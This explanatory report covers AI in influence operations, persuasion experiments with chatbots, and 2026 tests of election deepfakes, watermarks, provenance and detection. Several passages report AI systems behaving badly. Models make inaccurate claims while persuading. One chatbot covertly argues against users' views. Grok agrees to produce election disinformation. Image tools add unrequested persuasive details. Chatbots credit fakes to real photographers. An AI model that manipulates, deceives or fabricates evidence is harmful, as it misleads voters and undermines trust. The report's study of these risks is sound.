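Investigators can rarely measure how many people an operation persuaded, so they look at how far its messages travelled. OpenAI uses the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, now the company's principal investigator, devised for the Brookings Institution in 2020. It grades operations in steps, according to whether their material has spread beyond the operators' own accounts into real communities, the mainstream media or public life.

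OpenAI gave the lowest grade to a campaign on X that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. Most of the posts drew little or no visible engagement, and OpenAI found no evidence that genuine accounts with large followings had spread the claims.

| Category | How far the material spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, no breakout | False claims on X about ChatGPT users' data |
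| 2 | Several platforms without breakout, or one platform with it | The Iranian comments |
| 3 | Several platforms, with some breakout to real users | The International Burke Institute (low end) |
| 4 | Mainstream media | The Iranian articles |
| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people respond or pass it on | The Russian operation in Latin America |
| 6 | A policy response, other concrete action or a call for violence | None reported by OpenAI |

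The two grades for the Iranian operation are the most informative because the same operators used the same chatbot for both comments and articles. They relied on their own accounts to spread the comments, while the articles reached the audiences of established outlets.

The scale grades the kind of spread an operation achieved, so a high grade does not necessarily mean a large audience. The Russian operation received a 5 because a political figure responded to one of its stories. In 2024, OpenAI put a Russian-origin operation called Stop News in Category 3, largely because of apparent "information partnerships". OpenAI found that by August 2025 the operation's core X account, "Newstop Africa", had 172 followers and had never received more than four retweets on a post. A YouTube channel with an AI newsreader had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI saw no evidence that anyone had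 shared the videos elsewhere or cited them in the media.

OpenAI says that among the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years, those that got material into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. That is probably true, but the scale would show this pattern by definition, because media coverage earns a 4. Each grade also covers everything the operators did, so the 5 does not measure what ChatGPT contributed.

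The scale may also miss operations that write articles for chatbots to pick up. A chatbot that searches the web can find an article that almost nobody has read and repeat its claims to a user who never sees the byline. To find out whether this works, researchers would have to ask chatbots the same questions many times and trace false answers back to planted pages. The results would depend heavily on which questions they chose, because the only pages about an obscure rumour may be those that spread it, whereas a question that ordinary users ask will usually have many better sources.

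### DCWeekly before and after it adopted AI

DCWeekly was a fake American news site that belonged to a Russian influence operation. It switched from copying articles to having a language model rewrite them, which gave researchers a rare chance to compare the same outlet with and without AI. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and colleagues (2025) collected 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023.

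Until 20 September 2023, the site mostly copied stories word for word from sources such as The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and the Russian broadcaster RT. After that date the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still came from other outlets, largely Fox News and Russian state media. Some articles still contained notes from the model. One named OpenAI's GPT-3, and others mentioned instructions to favour Republicans or take a cynical tone about NATO.

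The site published 2.4 times as many articles a day after the switch. Its output had slowed in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier period before the slowdown as their baseline, which makes the increase more credible. But copying and pasting already took very little effort, so it isn't obvious why rewriting should have raised output. The model also scored stories for importance, which probably sped up their selection, and it let the operators use some sources that first needed translation or a different slant. The operators may also have had more staff or money by then, and Wack and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out other internal changes.

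They also conclude that the site covered a wider range of topics. They gave an article a low score if it stuck to one topic and a higher score if it mixed several. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55%, though they call it "almost twice". Because they scored each article separately, this mainly shows that individual articles mixed more topics. The wider choice of sources is better evidence of broader coverage. The news also changed, since Hamas attacked Israel 17 days after the switch, and comparing autumn with summer can't fully separate the effect of that change from the effect of AI.

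To test persuasion, the researchers took ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and analysed responses from 880 American adults. Reading an article from either period substantially increased agreement with its main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site about equally credible in both periods. The difference was 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.513).

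This is good evidence that the switch did not make the articles much worse. It does not show that a model can write propaganda from scratch as well as a person can, because the rewritten articles kept the facts and quotations of human journalists. The test used only ten articles from each period, all on one subject, so it could have missed a modest difference. The participants had also agreed to read the articles, so the test did not measure how well the operators could find readers.

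The site helped spread more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users and some members of the US Congress repeated one of them, a false claim that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. By the standard OpenAI applied in Latin America, that reach would merit a 5. Wack and colleagues describe these stories as carefully crafted, and think the mass of rewritten news served mainly to make the site look genuine. AI may therefore have done more to disguise the site than to help create its most successful false stories.

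The BBC and Clemson researchers exposed DCWeekly in December 2023. Within months, several similar sites appeared, posing as news outlets from other American cities.

### Whether AI solves the propagandist's main problem

Many AI-assisted operations have failed because hardly anyone saw their material, a problem that producing more text does little to solve. The Record reported that no operation in OpenAI's first report on such operations, in 2024, scored above 2. Two campaigns in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) scored 1 and 2. CyberScoop points out that OpenAI has a stake in that case, since it has raised money for data centres and the report describes fake Americans joining the debate against them. But that stake would give OpenAI more reason to exaggerate such a campaign than to give it a low score.

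In 2024, an earlier Iranian operation used ChatGPT to write short social media comments and long articles for fake news websites. Maginative's *OpenAI Disrupts Iranian Influence Operation That Used ChatGPT* reports that it received a grade of 2, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) found no sign that the content had reached a meaningful audience. The operators exposed in 2026 also used ChatGPT for long articles, but they placed them in existing outlets and received a grade of 4. Improvements to ChatGPT in the meantime may have contributed to the higher grade, but the choice of outlet seems a better explanation.

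Another view is that AI removes the language errors and labour costs that used to limit such operations. The Burke Institute's operators told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian. An article on the institute's website, which ChatGPT did not write, referred to Germany's former governing "traffic-light coalition" as the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light. A good language model would probably have corrected the mistake.

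The potential savings in labour are large. Russia's Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 items a week with a team of 400 at its height in 2016, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. DCWeekly averaged about 660 articles a week over the period that Wack and colleagues studied. The figures aren't directly comparable, since the agency also ran hundreds of accounts and groups, and DCWeekly took its news from others. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) had predicted that each text could cost little more than the electricity needed to run the model. People would still have to review the results, and the notes left in DCWeekly's articles suggest that nobody did so carefully.

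The evidence supports each view for a different kind of operation. Fluent text adds little to a network of fake accounts that no real person follows. It helps more when operators must convince an editor, who can reject a bad article but may put a good one in front of thousands of readers. The higher grades in 2026 do not show that AI has become generally more effective for influence operations, because the operation with the highest grade used it mostly for office work. OpenAI judged that both operations closely resembled complex ones from before AI, with some of the work made easier.

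Operators also risk exposure when they use a company's chatbot, as the Russians' internal reports showed. They could avoid this by running an open-weight model on their own computers. In laboratory tests, *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) found that small open-weight models could keep up a consistent political persona across many topics and conversations. The tests did not measure whether such personas would attract attention. But operators who switched to these models would leave no prompts for OpenAI to find, so investigators would have to rely on outward signs such as reused names, copied articles and authors whom no editor has met.

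## Experiments on whether chatbots change political opinions

Covert operations often fail because hardly anyone sees their material. Researchers can avoid that problem by paying people to talk to a chatbot, then measuring how much the conversation changes participants' opinions. In three large studies from 2025 and 2026, a single conversation typically moved political opinions by between 4 and 13 points on a 100-point scale. In a fourth study, a chatbot that argued covertly for eight weeks had almost no effect.

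### How researchers measure persuasion

Participants first rate how strongly they agree with a political statement, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each person either to a chatbot that argues for the statement or to a control group that has no persuasive conversation. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average except for the conversation.

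Suppose 200 people start with an average agreement of 40. After the conversation, the 100 who talked to the persuasive chatbot average 52, and the 100 in the control group average 43. The control group's rise must have another cause, such as having to think about the question twice. The effect of the conversation is therefore 52 minus 43, or nine percentage points, rather than the first group's full rise of 12.

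An average shift of nine points could mean that everybody moved by nine points, which would leave a firm opponent at 29 instead of 20, or that one person in ten moved by 90. It does not mean that 9% of people changed sides. Some studies instead ask a yes-or-no question and measure the change in the share who say yes, so their points are not interchangeable with these.

### Nineteen models and 707 issues

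The largest of the four studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), ran in Britain from December 2024 to May 2025. It had 76,977 adults each talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants were paid even if they stopped after two exchanges, but on average they had seven exchanges in nine minutes. The average version of the chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 points. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

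The researchers wanted to know what makes a model persuasive. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, with a gain of 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from large amounts of text, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, though they were probably the same size, and OpenAI had post-trained them differently.

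Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model on about 56,000 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop from about six points to nine, matching the older version of GPT-4o. A propagandist with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot from an open-weight model.

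The instructions given to the model also affected how persuasive it was. Of eight strategies, supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values was less effective than that simple instruction.

The changes that produced these gains also made the chatbots less accurate. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings largely agreed with those of professionals, rated 81% of all the claims accurate. It rated 78% of the newer GPT-4o's claims accurate under the other strategies, but only 62% when the researchers told the model to supply facts. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, and about 30% of their claims were inaccurate.

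The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Falsehoods may become more common when a model has to keep producing claims and runs short of true ones.

### Conversations about candidates in three countries

Many people have no firm view on a given policy, but most voters in a national election have a firm view of the main candidates. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues therefore ran experiments during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). Each participant talked to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

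The American experiment had more than 2,000 participants. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that after about six minutes, the chatbot that supported Kamala Harris had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The effect was much larger in Canada and Poland, at about 10 points among voters who favoured the other side, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). Those experiments involved 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. Americans had been hearing about Donald Trump for years, so a chatbot probably had less to tell them. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

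The American effect was roughly four times that of the average political advertisement tested in 2016 and 2020, but such advertisements have little effect. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which they moved vote choice by 0.7 points, a result that could have been chance.

Lin and colleagues told the models to be truthful, but in all three countries the models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. Checking each claim would not remove every problem. David Rand, a senior author on both this study and the British one, pointed out that accurate claims can still mislead by what they leave out.

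### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

How much a persuasive chatbot adds depends on how well a person could persuade the same people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June, directly compared AI with human persuaders. In four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 typed conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions and tested several kinds of human persuader.

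| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The human debaters included four world champions, chose the ten issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Of the participants who at first opposed the position they heard, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

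The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI's lead over the debaters, measured within each experiment, shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1, but the debaters' own improvement could have been due to chance.

In the last experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for years. However, a £1 survey bonus is much easier to give away than one's own savings.

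These results come from typed conversations between strangers. Canvassers could not use their voice or presence, which they normally rely on, and the software stopped people from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. Those rules kept AI-written text out of the human conversations, but they also slowed the humans down. The results are most relevant to campaigns that send text messages, and much less so to door-to-door canvassing.

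In September 2026, between five and ten months after the policy conversations, 2,782 participants answered the questions again. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The lasting effect of AI is some evidence that participants had not just been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, its participants received another £1, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

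### Eight weeks of covert arguments

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, moved the test closer to ordinary use. They assigned 3,160 people at random to one of three conditions:

- a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally
- an unmodified chatbot
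- an unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation

Eight weeks of covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The second figure is about twice those in the British studies, but they aren't directly comparable because the British studies used a 0–100 scale. Velez and colleagues also report the effects in standard deviations, which express a change relative to how widely people's opinions vary. The covert arguments had an effect of 0.034 and the open conversation 0.36, more than ten times as large. If the three groups were of equal size, each had about 1,050 people, probably too few to distinguish an effect of 0.034 reliably from zero.

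The covert chatbot may have failed because hints dropped into other conversations persuade poorly, or because people seldom raise economic policy with a chatbot. If the second explanation is right, a chatbot that steered conversations towards politics might do better, but it would also be easier to notice. The study is the best evidence so far on whether the effects of small attempts at persuasion add up over time, which studies of single conversations cannot show.

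### Personal targeting and the number of claims

People have feared microtargeting, the practice of tailoring messages to each voter's personality, since the consultancy Cambridge Analytica harvested Facebook users' data for political campaigns. In the 2025 British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of giving models information about participants, such as their age, party and reasons for their views. This added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point in any of the experiments. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) similarly found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive to Americans than a generic one.

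There is also evidence that personal data makes a chatbot more persuasive. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had people debate either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had its opponent's personal details, it was more persuasive than the human in 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. That study had 900 participants, so the much larger British one deserves more weight. A chatbot can also respond to whatever a person tells it, so a profile may add little. Personal data could still help a campaign decide whom to contact, which these experiments did not test.

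The number of factual claims seems to matter much more. In the 2025 experiments, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. This is only a correlation, but the 2026 study tested the effect more directly. Elite debaters took about a minute and a half to write each reply and averaged 54 words, while AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

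The number of claims cannot be the whole explanation, though. Judging by the reported increase after coaching, the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, yet they were as persuasive as the slowed-down AI, which made 12. People may choose better arguments than the AI does or present each one more persuasively.

Whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false. In *Language models are persuasive*, the psychologist Tom Stafford considers the research good news, because people change their minds when they receive facts and arguments. This is encouraging only if the facts are true, since participants could hardly tell when they weren't.

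### From the experiment to an election

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps: a voter must first receive a message and then accept it. The experiments measure only the second step, because people who sign up for a paid survey have already agreed to pay attention, and campaigns cannot count on voters to do so.

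*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) quotes an estimate that persuading one voter by chatbot costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The saving is useful but not transformative, even though the chatbot's words cost almost nothing. It is also hard to find enough people who will talk to a political chatbot. The estimate predates the most persuasive models, and *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) has since found that newer models outperform standard campaign advertisements.

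Some campaigns in the 2026 US midterms tried using chatbots to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes their use by Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia. Such a chatbot can hold thousands of conversations in a day. But *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that in one campaign only 1.7% of targeted voters replied, and most of those soon lost interest.

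At that rate, a campaign that texts 100,000 voters gets 1,700 replies. Suppose, generously, that each conversation has the effect Lin and colleagues found in the United States, and that a four-point shift on their scale means 4% of these people change their vote. The campaign would gain 68 votes, and about 23 of them would remain after a month. That could decide a town council race but is very unlikely to decide a Senate race. Sending the texts in the final week would leave less time for the effect to fade, but that is also when voters receive the most messages from others.

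People who reply may also differ from people who join experiments. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine that a campaigner or an AI chatbot contacted them, and found a penalty both for trying to persuade and for using AI. A voter who resents the message may think less of the candidate, and an experiment with willing participants would miss that effect.

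Each participant in the experiments also heard only one side, whereas in an election the other party can answer, perhaps with its own chatbot. Lin and colleagues found that chatbots could move voters in either direction, so two campaigns with equally good chatbots would partly cancel out each other's effect. The danger is greater when only one side has the best model, or when the company that supplies both sides decides which positions its model will argue for.

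Winning a vote also takes more than changing an opinion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that effects on attitudes and on actions can be unrelated. A chatbot that changes someone's opinion on housing may not make them any more likely to vote.

Tadepalli goes further and concludes that AI persuasion does not work outside the laboratory. One of his reasons is that Republicans, the main buyers of AI-made ads, did worse in the midterms than the polls had predicted, but people who watch an ad do not converse with a chatbot. The low reply rate is a better argument for his conclusion.

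### The chatbots people already consult

Many people already ask general-purpose chatbots about politics. *IA, dis-moi pour qui voter* (Badouard, 2026) describes a debate in France about whether this will influence the coming election campaign. Campaigns may struggle to start conversations with voters, whereas a company that runs a popular chatbot already has an audience. Users may also trust a chatbot's explanation of a policy more than a candidate's text message.

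Chatbots' ordinary answers seem to have little effect on political opinions, but the evidence is mixed. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* found that models persuaded people when researchers told them to argue for a side, but that ordinary informational conversations had no meaningful effect. Other research has found that chatbots can shift users' views without being told to.

The covert experiment comes closest to testing deliberate abuse, and its result is reassuring for any single user, but a tiny effect can matter across many users. If ten million voters used a slanted chatbot and one in a hundred changed sides, those 100,000 people would be enough to decide a close national election. However, Velez and colleagues measured opinion on one economic policy, and people change their party less easily than their view on a policy. A company doing this would also have to keep the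 manipulation secret for weeks, while journalists and rivals could put the same questions to its chatbot.

### Correcting false beliefs

The same ability can correct mistakes, as in the experiment where short conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories. *Just the Facts* (2026) examined why this works. A chatbot not instructed to persuade, but able to offer relevant facts and counterarguments, reduced belief by 11.6 points, about as much as one instructed to persuade. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, the effect was much weaker.

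Another version of the chatbot wrote about half as many words and made a third fewer claims, with no detectable loss of persuasiveness. The number of claims may still matter. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed their AI down, it made fewer claims and was less persuasive. If persuasion fell at the same rate here for each proportional cut in claims, making a third fewer would reduce it by only about 1.5 points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss.

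A model's factual claims do not always move people toward the truth, because they can be false or one-sided. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and participants rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative than the one that argued against it.

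Corrections afterwards reversed the damage, and instructing the models to say only accurate things made them far less able to promote a conspiracy theory. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote one. These are promising safeguards for a company's own chatbot, but anyone running an open-weight model can leave the instruction out.

Users can also learn to be more careful. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports some success with a short warning before the conversation. But warnings can also make people resist accurate corrections. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to correct misconceptions about economic policy in conversations with 2,144 Americans. When a short message told participants that the chatbot was biased against their party, they argued back more, and the correction lost 28% of its effect. A politician who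 dislikes what chatbots say about his policies could therefore call them biased, whether or not they are, to make voters less likely to believe them.

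## Tests of refusals, watermarks and detection in 2026

Chatbots can correct false beliefs, but many can also make pictures and documents that seem to confirm them. Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, tested popular AI products on both, using false claims about American elections, such as rigged voting machines and mass voting by noncitizens. It repeated part of the study in October, shortly before the midterms.

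### Six chatbots and familiar conspiracy theories

The researchers posed as people who sympathised with the claims. They took their material from the profiles and posts of real election deniers, and kept pressing when a chatbot disagreed. Ahmed (2026), who worked on the study, reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that all six chatbots consistently declined to endorse the claims.

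The details of the answers were less reliable. Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, interviewed Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study. A third of the answers contained a factual error, a third contained broken links or misleading citations, and half had at least one of these problems. Claude, for example, correctly explained why bribing a single election worker would not rig an election, but added that ballots are counted only when party observers are present, which no state requires. Many of the broken links led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down.

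The chatbots probably did well because fact-checkers have been debunking these stories for years. Norden expects the same themes to return at every election, which would help the chatbots. A new accusation against one candidate is harder for them to handle. On 20 October, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico of misconduct, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The British fact-checker Full Fact found a Gemini model citing fake news articles as evidence that King Charles III had intervened in London's affairs.

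Such failures do not seem to be typical. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment run with NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. Popular chatbots mostly disputed falsehoods spread by foreign states. The AI summaries above search results did so less often, though still most of the time.

### The fakes the tools produced

Every generation tool the Brennan Center tested produced convincing false content. The results included a picture of someone pushing a pile of mail ballots into a drop box, a forged government memo claiming millions of ineligible voters, and an invented raid on people registering voters. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) quotes The Atlantic's description of other results, including deepfake videos of government officials. Norden said the tools sometimes added persuasive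 details nobody had requested, such as government seals.

Most chatbots refused to help prepare such material in bulk. Grok agreed to, and its response stated that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities. Different versions of ChatGPT applied different standards to the same fake memo, a gap OpenAI has since closed. Tools often made most of the picture but left out the incriminating detail. Ahmed thinks an outright refusal would sometimes be better.

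The researchers then showed the fakes to chatbots and asked whether the images were authentic. Most chatbots got it wrong, even about images they had made. Some connected a fake to a real event or credited it to a real photographer, which could convince a doubtful voter that the picture was genuine.

These tests show what the tools will make for someone who tries, but not how many people try or how many voters see the results. AI also helps more with some of these fakes than with others. Anyone with a word processor could already forge a memo, but faking a photograph of a ballot-stuffer used to require an actor and a drop box, or some skill at photo editing.

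### Which products changed by October

In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) reran the spring tests on six image generators. Two had become laxer, one had improved and three had changed little, so the headline is too sweeping. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) adds details about Gemini.

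| Product | Spring 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Occasionally made realistic fakes | Consistently answered requests about election fraud with cartoons |
| Gemini | Put a visible watermark on its images | Made more realistic images without a visible watermark, but kept a hidden one |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made it, with some garbled text |

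ChatGPT's improvement may be limited to some subjects. Six days after the Brennan Center published its October results, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new image generator had produced images supporting false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. The Brennan Center's prompts were about election fraud, and a safeguard for that subject might not have covered claims about candidates. The two groups may also have tested different versions of the generator.

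OpenAI rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of the main parties' candidates in the month before the 2024 election (cited in Greene et al., 2025). Many of those users presumably wanted a joke or an illustration, so the figure does not measure how many deceptions the refusals prevented.

Older tests don't show image generators becoming steadily stricter. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) tested four of them before the 2024 election, and the worst, Midjourney, produced election disinformation in 65% of attempts. In *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025) got Google's Nano Banana Pro to illustrate all 30 of the false claims they tried, so the true rate for similar claims is probably above about 90%. The two tests used different claims, some of them about health and consumer brands, so the rise from 65% to 100% doesn't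 establish that generators became less strict.

### How a refusal works

A company can stop a request by training the model to decline certain tasks, by filtering the user's words before the model acts on them, or by filtering the finished picture before the user sees it. A product can also change the request instead of blocking it, as ChatGPT does when it draws a cartoon.

Refusals cannot help people judge a picture that is already circulating, because a refusal leaves no trace in any file. If ChatGPT refuses to make an image of someone stuffing a ballot box, a similar image on Facebook could be a real photograph or made with another tool. Refusals also have to work every time, because once one request succeeds, people can copy the fake without limit.

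How often a product refuses depends partly on its maker's choices. In NewsGuard's 2026 audit of voice assistants, Amazon's Alexa+ repeated none of the false claims it was given and did better than its competitors. The companies disclose too little about their safeguards for outsiders to explain the difference.

### Visible and hidden watermarks

A visible watermark is a logo or line of text that the generator places on a picture. Viewers can see at a glance that a particular tool was probably used, but the mark is weak proof because anyone can paste a similar logo onto a real photograph. The absence of a watermark proves nothing, since many generators never add one and people often crop the edges of pictures to fit a post or profile.

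A hidden watermark is a pattern of changes, too small to see, spread across a picture. In a much simplified version, the generator picks 10,000 points and makes each slightly brighter or darker according to a secret pattern. A detector that knows the pattern counts how many points match it. In an unmarked picture, about 5,000 would match by chance, and the count would fall within 50 of that about two-thirds of the time. If 5,500 match, coincidence is practically impossible. If compression destroys more than half of the signal and only 5,200 match, coincidence is still unlikely, because an unmarked picture would reach that count only about once in 30,000 times. Real systems, such as Google's SynthID, use trained neural networks to place and read the mark.

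A hidden watermark can survive a good deal of ordinary reposting, but shrinking a picture, compressing it repeatedly or photographing it on a screen can weaken the mark until the detector misses it. Finding a mark is strong evidence that a certain company's tool made or edited the picture. It does not show that the scene is false, since a photographer may only have used the tool to remove a lamp post. A politician could still point to the mark to dismiss a genuine photograph. Not finding a mark means only that the detector could not read that company's mark in that copy, so the picture could still have come from another company's tool.

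### Signed provenance data

Provenance data is information attached to a file that records how and with what tool it was made. The main industry standard is called C2PA. A signature lets other people check that nobody has altered the record:

1. The camera, editing program or AI generator writes the record.
2. It calculates a short code, called a hash, from the contents of the file. Changing even one pixel gives a different hash.
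3. It signs the record and the hash with a secret key that belongs to its maker.
4. A viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature with a matching public key.

If both checks succeed, the holder of the key signed this record for this exact file. That is better proof of origin than a watermark, but it does not prove that the picture is truthful, because a camera will also sign a photograph of a staged scene. Most pictures have no signed record, so a missing record does not indicate that a picture is fake.

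Provenance data is also the easiest of these safeguards to lose by accident. A screenshot creates a new file without the original record, and many websites and messaging apps discard attached data when they compress an upload. People are most likely to see a fake after several reposts, by which point the record has often been lost.

Even when a mark survives, the viewer needs software to detect it. After California's labelling law took effect in August, Gemini was the only chatbot in the Brennan Center's tests that read the data attached to images, and it became better at identifying those made by AI. It also gave less definite answers, telling users what data it had found and advising them to look for other sources. Norden points out that one company's tool may not be able to read another's marks. A voter with a picture of unknown origin might have to try several tools.

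### Detection software and the base rate

Detection software works without cooperation from the picture's maker. Developers train it on large numbers of real and AI-made pictures until it learns statistical differences between them, for instance in texture and noise. It gives each new picture a score and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real pictures. Compression can erase the traces the software relies on, and a new generator may leave different ones.

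The chance that a flagged picture is fake depends on the base rate, meaning how common fakes are among the pictures tested. Suppose 1% of 10,000 pictures are fake, and a detector catches 95% of fakes but wrongly flags 5% of real pictures. It will flag 95 of the 100 fakes and 495 of the 9,900 real ones, so only 95 of the 590 flagged pictures, or about 16%, are fake.

An unflagged picture is 99.95% likely to be real, up from 99% before the test. For half of the flagged pictures to be fake, the detector would have to wrongly flag just under 1% of real pictures instead of 5%. The detector in the study of Canada's election had about that error rate on real pictures.

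The same imperfect detector is much more useful to a fact-checker who tests only suspicious pictures. If half of those are fake, 95% of the pictures it flags will be fake. A social network that used it to scan every upload would wrongly label hundreds of real photographs as fake for every hundred fakes it caught. Asking a chatbot whether a picture looks fake is worse than either, because nobody knows its error rates and it may give a made-up reason for its guess.

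### The duties in California and the European Union

In 2024 the leading AI companies promised at the Munich Security Conference to limit AI's harm to elections. Norden could no longer find the website that published the agreement and had seen no recent reports on whether the companies were keeping their promise. Lawmakers have since made some of these safeguards compulsory.

California's AI Transparency Act became operative on 2 August 2026, seven months later than planned. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) sets out what it required of companies whose generators had more than one million monthly users:

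- a hidden disclosure in AI-made images, video and audio
- the option for users to add a visible one
- a free public detection tool

The original text of the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) requires visible disclosures to be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible, but lets users choose whether to include one. Google's decision to remove Gemini's automatic visible watermark therefore seems compatible with that version if Google offers users the option. According to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, the duties do not cover text, so they would not have revealed that Iran's invented reporters used ChatGPT.

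Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that SB 1000, enacted on 30 September 2026 with immediate effect, removed the one-million-user threshold from the state's AI transparency law and overhauled its duties on detection and provenance. The law now generally covers small apps that anyone in California can use.

An earlier amendment, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), added duties for large online platforms from January 2027, including showing users the provenance data that a file carries. These duties address a weakness of hidden marks, which are useless if the platform distributing the picture strips them out (ComplianceHub, 2026). Duties for makers of cameras and other recording devices begin in 2028.

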